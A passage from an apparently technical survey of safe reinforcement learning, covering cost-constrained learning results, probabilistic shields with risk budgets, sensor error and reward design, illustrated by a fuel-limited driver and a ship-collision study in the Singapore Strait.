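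A version that learns from recorded data kept its average cost within the limit on all 38 benchmark tasks. Training and evaluation took minutes, compared with two to three hours for other methods. On one task, however, the cost averaged 0.79 times the limit with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some results must have been far over the limit. The proof also assumes exact cost estimates, whereas the tested version learned them.

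### Shields

A shield is a filter that blocks an agent's unsafe actions. A common design permits an action if the agent can take it and still keep its total risk at or below a limit. Suppose an action causes an accident with probability 0.01, and the agent can avoid all further risk afterwards. A shield with a limit of 0.01 permits this action every time, so an agent that takes it 100 times has at least one accident with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

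*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns ranges for the transition probabilities and builds a shield from the worst or best case within them. To keep the computation manageable, the shield ignores the risk the agent has already taken, so its guarantee can stop holding. When no action is safe enough, the shield permits the safest action and any that are nearly as safe.

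*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that no shield of the usual kind can both guarantee a risk limit and permit every safe policy. For example, suppose a run enters one of two rooms with equal probability, each room has a shortcut with an accident risk of 0.1, and the overall limit is 0.05. Taking the shortcut in only one room gives an overall risk of 0.05, which is within the limit, but taking it in both gives 0.1. A shield that permits both shortcuts therefore allows policies that exceed the limit, while one that blocks either shortcut excludes a safe policy.

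*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids the conflict by adding the permitted future risk to the state. At each step, the agent chooses how much risk to permit after each action and outcome. The average of these amounts must not exceed the current permitted risk, and no state may receive less than the lowest risk achievable there. Every memoryless policy in the enlarged model is then safe. For example, a driver with 5 litres and a permitted breakdown risk of 0.05 can try the ferry and assign a risk of 0 to the town and 0.1 to the village with 3 litres. In the village, the driver can then take the pass with probability 1/2. The dual program found the same policy to be the best for this limit.

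*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks such a budget when an adversary chooses the transition probabilities. *ProSh* (2025) works without a model and estimates the lowest achievable cost from experience. It mixes the agent's choice with the safest estimated action to stay within the budget. If the estimates are slightly wrong, the policy may slightly exceed the budget. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), the state includes a remaining safety budget, and the agent infers unknown parameters while it acts.

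These budgets measure risk or expected cost, not fuel or time. An agent with limited fuel needs both kinds of budget, so each state would hold a place, a fuel level and a permitted risk. The shield with the permitted risk works for any known finite MDP, including an unfolding, but tracking both budgets increases the number of states.

### What the controller observes and what the reward measures

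The controller needs the current state and the accumulated reward as inputs. If the driver's fuel gauge may be wrong by up to a litre and reads 5, it is safe to start the counter at 4, because the true level is then never below the counter. The driver arrives with probability at least v₄ = 0.8, compared with 0.9 if the gauge were exact.

Rewards must also be non-negative. If the reward is fuel used, refuelling on the way counts as a negative reward. The remaining fuel can then rise again, so a solver can no longer finish one level before starting the next, and a run that exceeds the threshold might later return below it. If the tank has a limited capacity, the unfolded model is still finite, and a solver can treat it as one large reachability problem.

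The hardest assumption to check is that the reward measures the harm that matters. The driver's program includes only fuel and arrival, so it ranks a breakdown on the pass as no worse than waiting safely in the village, unless the planner limits breakdowns or includes them in the objective.

Brahmanage and Kumar's second test shows the same problem in a more realistic setting. They trained ship controllers on about two years of traffic data from the Singapore Strait and counted a close encounter whenever a ship came within 555 metres of another. They tested the controllers on the most congested fifth of the scenarios. The recorded captains had close encounters in 30% of cases. One competing method had the lowest rate, 11%, but its ships averaged 21 metres per second, almost five times the captains' speed, and never reached their destinations. Brahmanage and Kumar's own controller had close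 encounters in 26% of cases and reached the destination in 88%.
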